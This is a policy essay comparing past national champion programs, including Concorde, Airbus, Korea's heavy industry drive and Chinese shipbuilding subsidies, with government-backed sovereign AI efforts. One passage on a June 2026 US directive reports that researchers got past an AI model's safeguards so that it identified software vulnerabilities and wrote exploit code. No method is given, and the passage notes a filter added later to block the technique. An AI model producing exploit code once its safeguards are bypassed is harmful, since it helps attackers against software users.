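# What past national champion programs predict for sovereign AI

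## National champions and sovereign AI: what is being compared

A national champion is a firm or consortium that a government selects and supports so that the country has its own competitor in a strategic industry. Governments usually do this in response to a leading foreign firm, such as Boeing in airliners or IBM in computers. Most have subsidized the champion's research and development, but rarely as their only form of support. Some took shares in the firm or owned it outright. Many guaranteed it a market by signing multiyear contracts to buy its product. Tariffs, import quotas and limits on foreign investment kept rivals away from home customers. Officials also pressed domestic firms to merge, believing that only a large company could match the leader's scale, and Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation subsidized such mergers. Another form of support is launch aid, in which the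 government advances money to develop a product and the firm repays it only if the product sells, so taxpayers bear much of the loss if it does not.

National champion policies spread after 1945 and lost favor in the mid-1980s. *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies* (Alvarez, Gallezot and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at the French Treasury, compares eight countries from 1945 to 2000. Alvarez and colleagues attribute the retreat to a growing belief that the programs cost too much, and to European competition rules that made it harder for governments to favor particular firms. Critics argued that ministries are no better than investors at picking winning technologies, and that firms dependent on public money tend to capture the officials who provide it. Rival governments could also match one another's subsidies and cancel the effect. Those objections still stand, as Alvarez and colleagues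 acknowledge, but governments have returned to the policy. They introduced 381 new trade-related industrial policy measures in 2009 and 823 in 2019.

### What sovereign AI covers

Sovereign AI is a government-backed effort to bring AI infrastructure, models or data under a country's own control. These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training, or running huge quantities of text and other data through specialized chips. Using the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that the chips supply. The United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 15 percent, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. A frontier developer is an organization that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability,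 such as the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A middle power, in this debate, is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no frontier developer, which in practice means a country other than the United States and China.

The leading American developers keep their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run and adapt it. That can take a lot of compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. But a government that has downloaded such a model keeps it, whatever the developer or its home state later decides.

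Definitions of "sovereign AI" differ. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. The World Economic Forum's definition, quoted by CSET, centers on reducing reliance on foreign technology. A country with a well-drafted contract for American models might meet Chatham House's definition but would not meet the Forum's.

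A country's control over AI differs by layer. Almost no country controls the supply of chips, because American firms design most of the advanced ones and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). Data centers are easier to locate at home, but owning one does not guarantee full control. Noetra, a Japanese consortium that develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which will remain exposed to US jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). For models, a government can pay for training from scratch, adapt an open-weight model or license a foreign one. A law that keeps data inside the country does not by itself stop a foreign company from managing it, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered firms to hand over data they store abroad.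 Control over deployment depends on who runs the model and who can update it or switch it off.

Singh and Sengupta turn a similar list into a planning model. Their sovereignty index is S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the four capacities are control over data, compute, models and norms (the fit with local languages and values). Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, express the government's priorities. Capacity grows with spending x at a falling rate, as 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Model control gets an extra term, θ·D·C, so a country that neglects either data or compute loses this bonus. The best plan spends on each capacity until another dollar would add as much there as anywhere else, which usually means spreading the budget. That result depends on the assumption of diminishing returns. Sponsors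 of a champion typically expect the product to pay off only above some threshold of quality, so that half the money buys much less than half the result.

Which assumption fits depends on the government's goal. Frontier parity means having a domestic model as good as the best American or Chinese one. A fallback model only has to be good enough to keep ministries, hospitals and companies working if foreign suppliers cut them off, and a country can get one by training it or by hosting an open-weight model at home. A government that seeks control over use lets others build the models and focuses on where they run, which data they process and whose law applies. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, think smaller states can control inference, deployment, data and governance but cannot train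 models at the leaders' pace.

The value of sovereign AI as a fallback is disputed. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, considers fast followers, developers that aim to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier. Leicht argues that second-best models protect nobody if Washington locks away systems that are decisive for security and growth, and that importing models is cheaper if it does not. This may be too simple, because a mediocre model is worth having in cases between these two, such as a cutoff of a few weeks or a supplier that raises prices because its customer has nowhere else to go. Leicht partly concedes this, writing that fast followers weaken American leverage a little and give secure access where the frontier does not matter.

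The history of national champions is mainly relevant to governments that want to match frontier models or train their own fallback models. A government that wants only control over how AI is used is more like a careful buyer than the sponsor of a champion, so Concorde's commercial failure is poor evidence of how that government will fare.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received it at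 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on the market reproduced the same results in the company's own tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models it tested, so others can check.

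According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One of the two legal grounds for the new license requirement concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the requirement applied to every foreign person, including those from allied countries.

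G7 leaders met at Evian in France from June 15. French President Emmanuel Macron called the American move "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also explored a workaround with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies that would give "trusted partners" abroad access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy, went further and urged France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research. Leicht thought the allies had misread the event, and that Washington had hardly considered them when it used the fastest legal instrument to address a domestic cybersecurity worry.

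On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license rule for Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Mythos 5 went first to some US organizations while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce, and DW reported that OpenAI had also faced a request to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

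To supporters of sovereign AI, the episode showed that the risk of losing access is real. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny the GPS signal was enough for Europe to build Galileo. Sceptics can answer that a national champion training on American chips would still need American permission to buy them. Brookings expects that Washington could attach license conditions to those chips if middle powers tried to build together. Open-weight models are a cheaper hedge, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban made them more attractive to foreign customers. However, most of the strong ones are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict later generations. The June directive is good evidence that access can end suddenly, but a single 18-day episode is little evidence of how often that will happen or how long it will last.

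### Four questions, three tests and few cases

A government considering a national champion as a response to this risk needs to know what the program will cost, including in the years after the first product, and whether the champion can catch up with leaders who keep improving. It also needs to know how the program would change the number of frontier developers. A new champion may add one, but it may instead draw customers and staff from a weaker rival until that rival gives up, or provoke other governments into backing champions of their own. Finally, the government needs to consider international safety coordination, meaning agreements among states and developers on how to test dangerous systems and when to hold them back. More developers may make such agreements harder to reach, though a state with its own developer may also gain a place in the negotiations that it would otherwise lack.

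Whether a past program worked depends on which kind of success is measured. A program succeeds technically if its product works and matches its rivals, commercially if the product earns back its cost, and strategically if it gives the state secure supply or bargaining power. Alvarez and colleagues look first for a commercial result, meaning a product that wins a market and keeps its share after support ends. They accept a technological result where the government is the only customer.

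French nuclear power did badly on one of these tests and well on another. France built its first reactors to a national design between 1956 and 1960. In 1969 it switched to an American design licensed from Westinghouse, and the government pressed for a fully French technology only later in the 1970s. The early program lost as a contest between national designs, but France did very well at securing electricity, because the program of the 1970s installed three quarters of its current nuclear capacity in ten years. The opposite can happen in AI, where Leicht observes that some second-tier developers earn decent revenue without being real strategic assets to their home countries.

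Few past programs are comparable, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose a historian found ten and judged three successful. Even if the ten were a random sample, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 7 to 65 percent, a range consistent with both optimism and scepticism. The sample is also far from random, because writers remember champions that triumphed or failed spectacularly and forget firms that took a modest market share at modest cost before a larger company absorbed them. The surviving record therefore makes the policy look as if it has only two outcomes. It can also mislead about the success rate. Alongside Airbus, Alvarez and colleagues list three European aircraft projects that failed commercially, Concorde, Mercure and VFW-Fokker, and only Concorde is still widely remembered.

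Historians also judge the cases by different standards. Alvarez and colleagues count the nuclear program a success because of the capacity it installed, and France's computer plan of 1966 a failure because it created no lasting industry. Japan is harder to judge. Its government arranged mergers because it thought too much competition would leave firms too small, yet the industries that later won export markets were those where domestic competition stayed fierce. Advocates of champions can therefore credit Japan's success to state backing, while opponents can credit it to the competition that officials tried to suppress.

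## Statistical studies of targeted industries

The dispute over Japan is hard to settle from case histories because both sides can point to the same industries. Economists have therefore compared many industries at once to see whether those that received more government support did better than the rest. For decades the results mostly favored the skeptics. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), by the economists Richard Beason and David Weinstein, covered 1955 to 1990 and measured cheap state loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief. Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of this support went to slow-growing industries, and found no evidence that it raised productivity. Studies of South Korea and other countries gave similar results.

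### Why the older correlations misled

In their review *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Juhász, Lane and Rodrik argue that these correlations cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. A government that gives money to its friends will support weak industries and hold back growth. But a competent government will also spend most on the industries with the worst problems, and those industries may lag even after it has helped them. Similarly, patients who take the most medicine tend to be the sickest, even when the medicine works.

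The review illustrates the point with a small model in which an industry grows at the rate g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s). Here A is the industry's maximum growth rate, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures a market failure: investors keep only part of the benefit they create, so they invest too little. The subsidy s offsets part of this failure. The last term is the cost of administering the subsidy, which rises at an increasing rate as s grows. A government that cares only about growth raises s until the growth gained from a further small increase equals the growth lost to administration, where θA = φα′(s).

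Suppose A is 10 percent a year, φ is 10 and α(s) is s²/2, so that the best subsidy s equals θ. An industry with a mild market failure (θ = 0.2) then gets a subsidy of 0.2, which raises its growth from 8 to 8.2 percent. An industry with a severe failure (θ = 0.6) gets a subsidy of 0.6, which raises its growth from 4 to 5.8 percent. A researcher who plots growth against subsidies will see the heavily subsidized industry growing more slowly and may wrongly conclude that the money did harm.

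Beason and Weinstein's 1996 result is therefore what one would expect from either a wasteful ministry or a wise one. Juhász and colleagues also point out that Japan's government spent heavily on declining industries that it did not expect to lead the economy. The 1996 study is still evidence against the popular view that Japanese officials mostly backed future winners, but it provides much less evidence about what happened to the industries that officials did hope would win.

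Newer studies look for changes in support that had little to do with an industry's own prospects. Napoleon's blockade of Britain, for instance, sheltered cotton spinners in some French regions more than in others. Réka Juhász found that the better sheltered regions built more mechanized spinning capacity and kept the industry after the blockade ended. Walker Hanlon studied North American shipbuilders in the late nineteenth century and found that protected yards succeeded technically, by moving from wood to metal ships, but showed little sign of commercial success abroad.

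Accidents of this kind are limited as evidence because they show what happens when protection falls on an industry more or less at random, whereas governments choose which industries to protect. An opponent can argue that lobbyists will make those choices worse than random, and a supporter that careful officials will make them better. Juhász and colleagues accept both objections. They treat one episode, in South Korea, as the exception among these natural experiments because the government there deliberately used the full range of modern policy tools.

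### South Korea's heavy industry drive

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–1979, using records from 1967 to 1986. In January 1973, President Park Chung-hee's government picked six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its motive was largely military. President Nixon had declared in 1969 that the United States would stop giving direct military support to its Asian allies, and South Korea had no arms industry. The main tool was state-directed loans at interest rates about 5 percentage points below the benchmark. The favored industries also got tax breaks and exemptions from import duties. After Park's assassination in 1979, the new government dismantled most of these policies.

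The drive therefore started and stopped for reasons outside the industries, which makes it useful for statistical study. Lane's method, difference-in-differences, takes the gap between targeted and untargeted industries in each year and subtracts the gap in 1972. If untargeted industries tripled their output while targeted ones grew sixfold, the method would attribute only the extra doubling to the drive. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but Lane shows that they grew similarly from 1967 to 1972. Lane also repeats the test with the untargeted industries reweighted to resemble the targeted ones, and compares Korea's exports with those of the same industries in other countries.

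On Lane's preferred estimate, output in targeted industries grew 128 percent more than in other industries. A coarser dataset that goes further back gives a figure of about 77 percent. Prices in targeted industries ended up about 10 percent lower relative to other industries, and output per worker about 17 percent higher. Most of the extra output came from extra inputs, since employment rose by 64 percent, investment by 81 percent and spending on materials by 109 percent, all relative to untargeted industries. Lane also estimated that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain, was between zero and 6 percent higher in targeted plants from 1980 to 1986, depending on the method.

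The gap in output was still there in 1986, seven years after the support ended. Exports took longer to respond. Lane counts Korea as having a comparative advantage in a product when that product makes up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. Targeted industries became about 10 percentage points more likely to meet that standard, and the gains were still growing in the 1980s. An evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the drive's effect.

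Industries that bought from the targeted sectors gained too. For each additional percentage point of an untargeted industry's inputs that came from targeted sectors, its output rose by about 4.4 percent and its prices fell by about 0.5 percent. The price result is weaker than it looks, because those prices had begun to converge before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted sectors benefited little, perhaps because planners had picked industries near the start of the production chain. Lane found no sign that the drive reduced investment in the rest of manufacturing, although one would expect it to draw credit away from those industries.

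POSCO, the Korean steelmaker, is the best-known company to come out of this period. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked funding for an integrated steel mill, which turns iron ore into finished steel. The World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel." Park's government built the mill anyway, using money from Japan's postwar settlement with Korea, along with equipment and training from Japanese steelmakers. The mill opened at Pohang in 1973, and POSCO became one of the world's largest steel companies.

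Supporters of champions often cite POSCO to show that expert advice can be too cautious. The World Bank was probably right about Korea as it stood in 1969, but it was wrong to treat comparative advantage as fixed. Lane's results suggest that this would have been a mistake for heavy industry generally. Still, POSCO is weak evidence on its own. Bruce Blonigen's cross-country study of steel policies, which Juhász and colleagues contrast with Lane's, found that steel programs in developing countries usually hurt the exports of industries that buy steel. Korea itself tried and failed to promote shipbuilding in the 1960s.

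Lane's study gives strong evidence on whether a determined government can change what a country makes, but it does not estimate what the drive cost, so it cannot show whether the drive was worth the money. Later work on the same episode, using firm-level data, found that misallocation, meaning capital and labor stuck in firms that used them badly, got significantly worse during the drive. Other studies have estimated considerable long-run welfare gains.

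### Chinese shipbuilding and business stealing

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) mainly examines the cost of industrial policy in Chinese shipbuilding. Chinese yards made less than 10 percent of the world's ships around 2000. In 2006 a new Five-Year Plan named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and by 2009 China was the world's largest producer.

Governments rarely publish what they spend on such programs, partly because they fear that rivals will retaliate. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) explain in *Industrial Policy* how they infer the spending from firms' behavior. Suppose a shipyard's cost of building q ships is c₁q + c₂q². A yard that takes the market price P as given keeps building until one more ship would cost as much as it earns, so it builds q = (P − c₁)/2c₂. A government subsidy of s per ship raises this to (P − c₁ + s)/2c₂. With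 c₁ = 5, c₂ = 1 and a price of 15, an unsubsidized yard should build five ships. If it builds seven, and nothing else has changed, the hidden subsidy must be 4 per ship.

The full model does this with quarterly data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to 2014, accounting for steel prices, order backlogs and the yards' capital. Barwick and colleagues estimate support for opening or expanding yards in a similar way. If investors opened more yards than expected profits could justify, they infer that something made entry cheaper. The method counts any unexplained fall in Chinese costs as a subsidy, so it could overstate subsidies if better technology lowered costs. But they found no comparable break in costs in Japan or South Korea, and their estimates held up when they looked only at older yards, or only at a small type of cargo ship whose technology had barely changed.

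By these estimates, support between 2006 and 2013 totaled RMB 624 billion ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue over those years. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and quick licensing, made up RMB 431 billion, production subsidies RMB 156 billion, and investment subsidies RMB 37 billion. Some of this support may never have appeared in a budget, since a faster permit saves a yard money without costing the government much.

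The support raised China's share of the world market from about 29 percent to 42 percent. Only 30 percent of the extra Chinese output added to the world total, and the rest was business stealing, or sales that subsidized firms take from foreign rivals. South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20 percent, and yards in those two countries lost RMB 144 billion in profit. Chinese yards gained RMB 153 billion before entry and investment costs. Ship buyers worldwide gained RMB 290 billion from lower prices, but few of them were Chinese.

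Every 100 yuan of subsidy raised the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards by 18 yuan. The return was low partly because of the firms the subsidies attracted. Between 2006 and 2013, 143 yards entered the industry, compared with 64 in the model without subsidies. Many of the new yards were small and expensive to run, and they stood idle when orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. Idle yards still had to pay managers and maintain docks. Without these fixed costs, the return would have been 25 yuan instead of 18.

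Barwick and colleagues then used the model to test other subsidy designs. The table gives the gain to Chinese shipyards for every 100 yuan of subsidy.

| Design | Gain in lifetime profit | Gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All subsidies, as adopted | 18 | 72 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 | 66 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 | 153 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 | 153 |
| Production and investment support in the boom, 2006–2008 | 38 | 189 |
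| The same support in the slump, 2009–2013 | 70 | 168 |
| Support for all yards after 2013 | 37 | 85 |
| Support for the 56 most profitable yards after 2013 | 71 | 105 |

The shipbuilding subsidies were less effective together than separately, because each kept firms in business that another had attracted. Support was more effective in a slump because it brought idle docks into use, while in a boom it paid for expensive expansion at yards that were already full. China spent 90 percent of its money in the boom. In a separate set of simulations with steady demand, permanent support returned 47 yuan, temporary support 55, and temporary support for efficient firms 75. Support worked best when it lasted three to five years.

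None of these designs generated enough profit to cover its cost, though several raised revenue by more than the subsidy. That may explain the policy's popularity with local officials, whose promotions often depended on output and revenue targets. Choosing the right firms was also harder in practice than in the model. After the crisis, the government published a "White List" of favored yards, which leaned toward state-owned firms. Of the 56 listed firms in the data, only 31 were among the 56 that the model would have picked.

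The study also found that China's subsidies added dozens of yards at home and drove out very few abroad. The Japanese and South Korean yards that closed had accounted for 1.6 percent of world output. Most rivals stayed in business, though they shrank and earned less. Shipbuilding was a fragmented industry with thin markups, so a yard could lose a tenth of its sales and still survive. An industry with a handful of firms and very high fixed costs may behave differently, which is a question for formal models of market structure.

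### Subsidies and competition

Some evidence from China points toward keeping several firms competing. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), by Philippe Aghion and five co-authors, studied medium and large Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007 and found that subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries. Tariffs and cheap loans did not have this effect. A plausible explanation is that close rivals force a firm to spend the money on improving its product instead of keeping it as profit. China's White List, whose stated purpose was to create shipyards able to compete with international conglomerates, might instead suggest that governments should concentrate their money on a few firms.

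These findings are compatible. A list of 56 shipyards still leaves plenty of competition, and much of the gain from targeting came from not paying inefficient newcomers to enter. Korea had few large conglomerates, but they had to compete with Japanese firms in export markets. Barwick and colleagues note that the East Asian programs economists usually count as successes tied support to performance and withdrew it from firms that failed. Most Latin American programs of the same era had no such mechanism.

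If a government backs a single domestic AI developer and guarantees it public contracts, that developer has no rival at home. Competitive pressure would have to come from elsewhere, for example from letting ministries buy a foreign model when it is better, but that is difficult if the program is meant to avoid dependence on foreign models. Funding two or three domestic developers restores the rivalry but splits the computing budget.

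### Limits of the evidence for AI

The industries in these studies were mature. Korean planners could use Japan's industrial plan of 1958–1968 almost as a blueprint. Chinese yards expanded mostly in bulk carriers, simple cargo ships whose technology was decades old, and Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that yards became cheaper to run as they gained experience. Leaders in such industries advance slowly, which gives latecomers time to catch up. Frontier AI developers replace their best models within months, so a champion that needs five years to reach today's frontier will have matched obsolete models. The comparison is fairer for a government that wants only a fallback model, because it can follow a path others have already taken.

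Latecomers could also buy the technology. POSCO got its equipment and training from the Japanese firms it would later compete with, and Park's government let heavy industry import what it needed duty-free. China went further with cars by requiring foreign manufacturers to form joint ventures with local ones. Juhász and colleagues report an estimate that this improved the quality of the local partners' own cars by 4 to 13 percent, largely because workers moved between the firms. Foreign carmakers accepted the terms to reach a huge market. Few middle powers can offer leading AI developers anything similar in exchange for their weights and training methods, and the United States attaches conditions even to the chips. Published research and open-weight models partly make up for this, probably more for a follower than for a country trying to lead.

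Lane compares about 100 targeted industries with 176 others and reports an average, which can be high even if some of the industries fail. A sovereign AI program is usually a bet on one or two firms, so its result could be far from the average. The study also measures output relative to the rest of Korean manufacturing, so a targeted industry could more than double its relative output and remain behind Japan's. That was still worth having, because a second-best ship carries cargo and can be sold at a discount. Supporters and critics of sovereign AI disagree about how much a second-best AI model is worth.

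The studies also don't measure strategic value, although it was a motive in both countries. Korea's drive began as a plan for national defense. In China, 13 state-owned yards build both warships and commercial vessels, and their naval deliveries rose severalfold during the subsidy years. Barwick and colleagues treat this as suggestive, and say that geopolitical aims are among the hardest things to model. They also estimate that cheaper shipping raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, compared with subsidies of about $11 billion a year, but an increase in trade does not imply an equal gain in welfare.

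The shipbuilding model gives a minimum value for the benefits it does not price. At a return of 18 yuan for every 100 spent, the program broke even only if cheaper freight, a stronger navy and everything else outside the industry's profits were worth at least 82 yuan to the country. A government that expects its AI champion to lose money could do the same calculation in advance, and would then have to put a yearly value on secure access to a domestic model.

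## Aircraft: Concorde and Airbus

Two European aircraft programs allow a closer look at why one champion succeeds while another fails, which averages over many industries cannot explain. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and by 1967 they and West Germany were backing the slower, larger aircraft that became the Airbus A300. Both programs challenged the same American manufacturers. Concorde never recovered its development costs, while Airbus had overtaken Boeing by 2019.

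### Concorde

British state laboratories came up with the idea of a supersonic airliner. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a study based on government archives, reports that aircraft manufacturers at first doubted it could make money. In 1956 the government set up a committee on supersonic airliners, without a Treasury representative. Three years later the committee forecast that airlines might want 150 to 500 of the aircraft by 1970. The minister who then took the idea to the French later admitted that the department had never tried to estimate the size of the market, according to *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007), a history of failed British projects from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank.

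The treaty of November 1962 split Concorde's development cost, which officials put at £160 million, equally between Britain and France. It set no spending limit and had no cancellation clause, because Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, feared that the French would otherwise pull out. By June 1973 the estimate had reached £1,065 million. Much of the rise was inflation, but Myddelton calculates that the cost still more than tripled in real terms. About a third of the real increase came from correcting earlier estimates. The rest came from extra development work, because the original design did not meet requirements and engineers had to enlarge the wings, fuselage and fuel capacity. In March 1976 the government gave Parliament a figure of £1,154 million (Hansard, 1976).

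In 1968 the British manufacturer still expected to sell at least 200 to 250 Concordes. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970, carrying three times as many passengers, and airlines began to compete on price instead of speed. Pan American and TWA, the most prominent foreign customers, cancelled their options in January 1973. In 1974 British Airways estimated that Concorde cost more than three times as much to run per seat-mile. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft and sold nine, all to the state airlines of Britain and France, which paid less than the cost of production.

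In 1977 David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, estimated the combined loss on Concorde and Britain's AGR nuclear reactors at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. The reactors accounted for £2.1 billion, which leaves about £2.3 billion for Concorde, or roughly £17 billion in 2023 prices. The reactor figure was Henderson's upper estimate, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, so the Concorde figure is probably at the high end too. Henderson also tried to estimate the value of prestige and of technology that other industries might use, but after he subtracted the cost of engine noise and similar harms, the net effect was too small to matter.

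### Why governments could not stop it

Britain wanted to abandon Concorde at least four times between 1964 and 1974, and France at least three times, but never at the same time. When a new Labour government tried to withdraw in late 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue in The Hague and might win £200 million. Roy Jenkins, then the aviation minister, later heard strong hints that the French had been about to give way.

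The contracts also encouraged spending. Until 1968 they covered the manufacturers' costs and added a profit. After that, firms earned less if costs rose, but they could recover the money by persuading officials to pay for improvements. The official who ran the program said the government's only real means of control was to cancel the whole project.

Kelsey found another reason in the archives. In 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was uneconomic and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. Rippon, a longtime supporter, left much of their case out of the paper that went to the Cabinet. Officials at the Board of Trade asked their minister to argue for cancellation, but he submitted a paper that avoided the question. By the time a new central policy unit reported in late 1971, the government had rescued Rolls-Royce from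 bankruptcy and was again negotiating to join the European Economic Community, for which it needed French goodwill. Lord Rothschild, who led the unit, wrote: "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." The unit still advised going ahead, for political reasons.

The United States ended its own supersonic airliner program in 1971 after spending more than $1 billion. Kelsey thinks this was easier for a country that had just landed people on the Moon than for Britain, where Concorde was one of the few products that seemed better than anything American. Britain continued with Concorde. In 1969 the Cabinet had wanted to leave the Airbus project, partly to support a British wide-body called the BAC 3-11. In December 1970 it cancelled the BAC 3-11 as well, partly because it could not afford both that and Concorde.

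### How Airbus differed

West Germany stayed out of Concorde because it doubted the economics, but in 1965 it joined Britain and France in studying a subsonic wide-body airliner. Two years later the three governments agreed to pay the full development cost, and in 1970 the partners set up Airbus Industrie as a consortium. Governments had defined Concorde's objectives, but they let the manufacturers define those of Airbus, according to Alvarez and colleagues.

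The first Airbus design had 300 seats. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) describes how Roger Béteille, who led the program, learned from airlines that Air France and Lufthansa wanted something smaller. He cut the aircraft to between 225 and 250 seats. The resulting A300B was cheaper to develop, partly because it could use a cheaper American engine instead of a Rolls-Royce one. Britain left the project and later returned with a smaller stake. *How Airbus took off* attributes its departure to the engine change, though the Cabinet's hopes for the BAC 3-11 clearly mattered too.

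Both programs divided the work by country. On Concorde, committees made decisions by consensus, Britain and France took turns providing the chairman, and each country had its own assembly line. On Airbus, French firms built the cockpit, a British firm the wings, German firms sections of the fuselage and a Spanish firm the horizontal tail, but one central team controlled design, purchasing and marketing. Béteille made English the official language and banned metric measurements so that the aircraft would be easier to sell in America. A program could therefore divide work along political lines and still succeed, as long as somebody had the authority to settle disputes in the customer's favor.

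Airbus also received launch aid. Suppose a government advances $1 billion to develop an aircraft and the manufacturer repays $2 million on each one it sells. If it sells 500, the government gets its money back, without interest. If it sells 200, taxpayers lose $600 million. With an ordinary loan, the manufacturer would owe the full amount either way. Launch aid lets a firm attempt projects too risky for it to finance privately, but it also weakens the firm's reason to avoid bad ones. Whether Airbus had fully repaid its advances later became part of a long trade dispute between the United States and the European Union.

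Air France ordered the first six A300s in 1971. The A300B entered service in 1974, just after the oil shock, and for several years it attracted few buyers beyond state-owned airlines and some early customers in Asia. It cost less to run than Concorde, but an official who looked only at the order books in 1976 might have expected it to fail commercially too. The A300B had two engines when almost every other wide-body had three or four, so it burned less fuel, and airlines cared more about fuel after 1973.

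In 1977 Eastern Air Lines leased four Airbus A300Bs and three spare engines for one dollar, terms that an ordinary private company could hardly have offered. The lease let an American airline test the aircraft's fuel savings on its own routes at almost no risk. The trial persuaded Eastern's chief executive, Frank Borman, who promoted the A300B as an American aircraft. About a third of its value came from American components. Airbus introduced the smaller A320 in 1988, when airlines were replacing Boeing and McDonnell Douglas jets they had flown for more than two decades.

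Sources give different dates for when Airbus became profitable because they measure different things. Alvarez and colleagues use 1991, when the consortium began to report an operating profit, meaning that its annual sales covered its running costs before interest. Works in Progress says that the A320 made Airbus profitable in the mid-1990s. It doesn't define profitability, but seems to mean that the business as a whole was reliably making money. Neither date marks when governments recovered their investment. The partners also remained separate companies until 2001, so a profit at the consortium does not show that each of them was profitable. Even by the earlier date, governments waited 21 years after the consortium's founding for it to become profitable.

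### Who paid and who gained

Ordinary price theory assumes many small sellers, so it is little help in judging whether the wait was worthwhile. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, start from the fact that large jets cost so much to develop that only a few manufacturers can recover the expense. Those few may earn unusually high profits. A subsidy that brings in a European manufacturer can move some of that profit to Europe and lower prices for airlines. But it also divides production among more firms, so each aircraft may cost more to make.

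Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, simulated the industry to estimate who gained and lost from Airbus. They found that Airbus would probably earn a comfortable return on the public money that launched it, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. Consumers would gain only modestly, because lost economies of scale and a weaker McDonnell Douglas would offset much of the benefit of competition. Ten years later, in *National and European Champions*, Seabright thought that events had confirmed the estimate. He also concluded that such subsidies are self-defeating for the world as a whole, even if they make sense for Europe. Airbus's gains at Boeing's expense resemble the business stealing in Chinese shipbuilding, except that Airbus's sponsors probably did better on their investment. Nobody has reliable accounts for the program, so the estimate of a favorable return depends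 on the model.

Some of the subsidy money also reached airlines, including foreign ones. Irwin and Pavcnik estimated in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 percent after the United States and the European Union agreed in 1992 to limit subsidies, which is consistent with a 5 percent rise in the manufacturers' cost of building each additional aircraft. If that estimate is right, European taxpayers had been helping to fund lower prices for airlines outside Europe.

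### The number of airliner makers

Three American companies, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, made wide-body jets in the 1970s. Lockheed left the business after losing billions of dollars on its L-1011. By the early 1990s Boeing had more than half the market for large airliners, Airbus about a third and McDonnell Douglas most of the rest. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas for $13 billion in 1997, which left two manufacturers.

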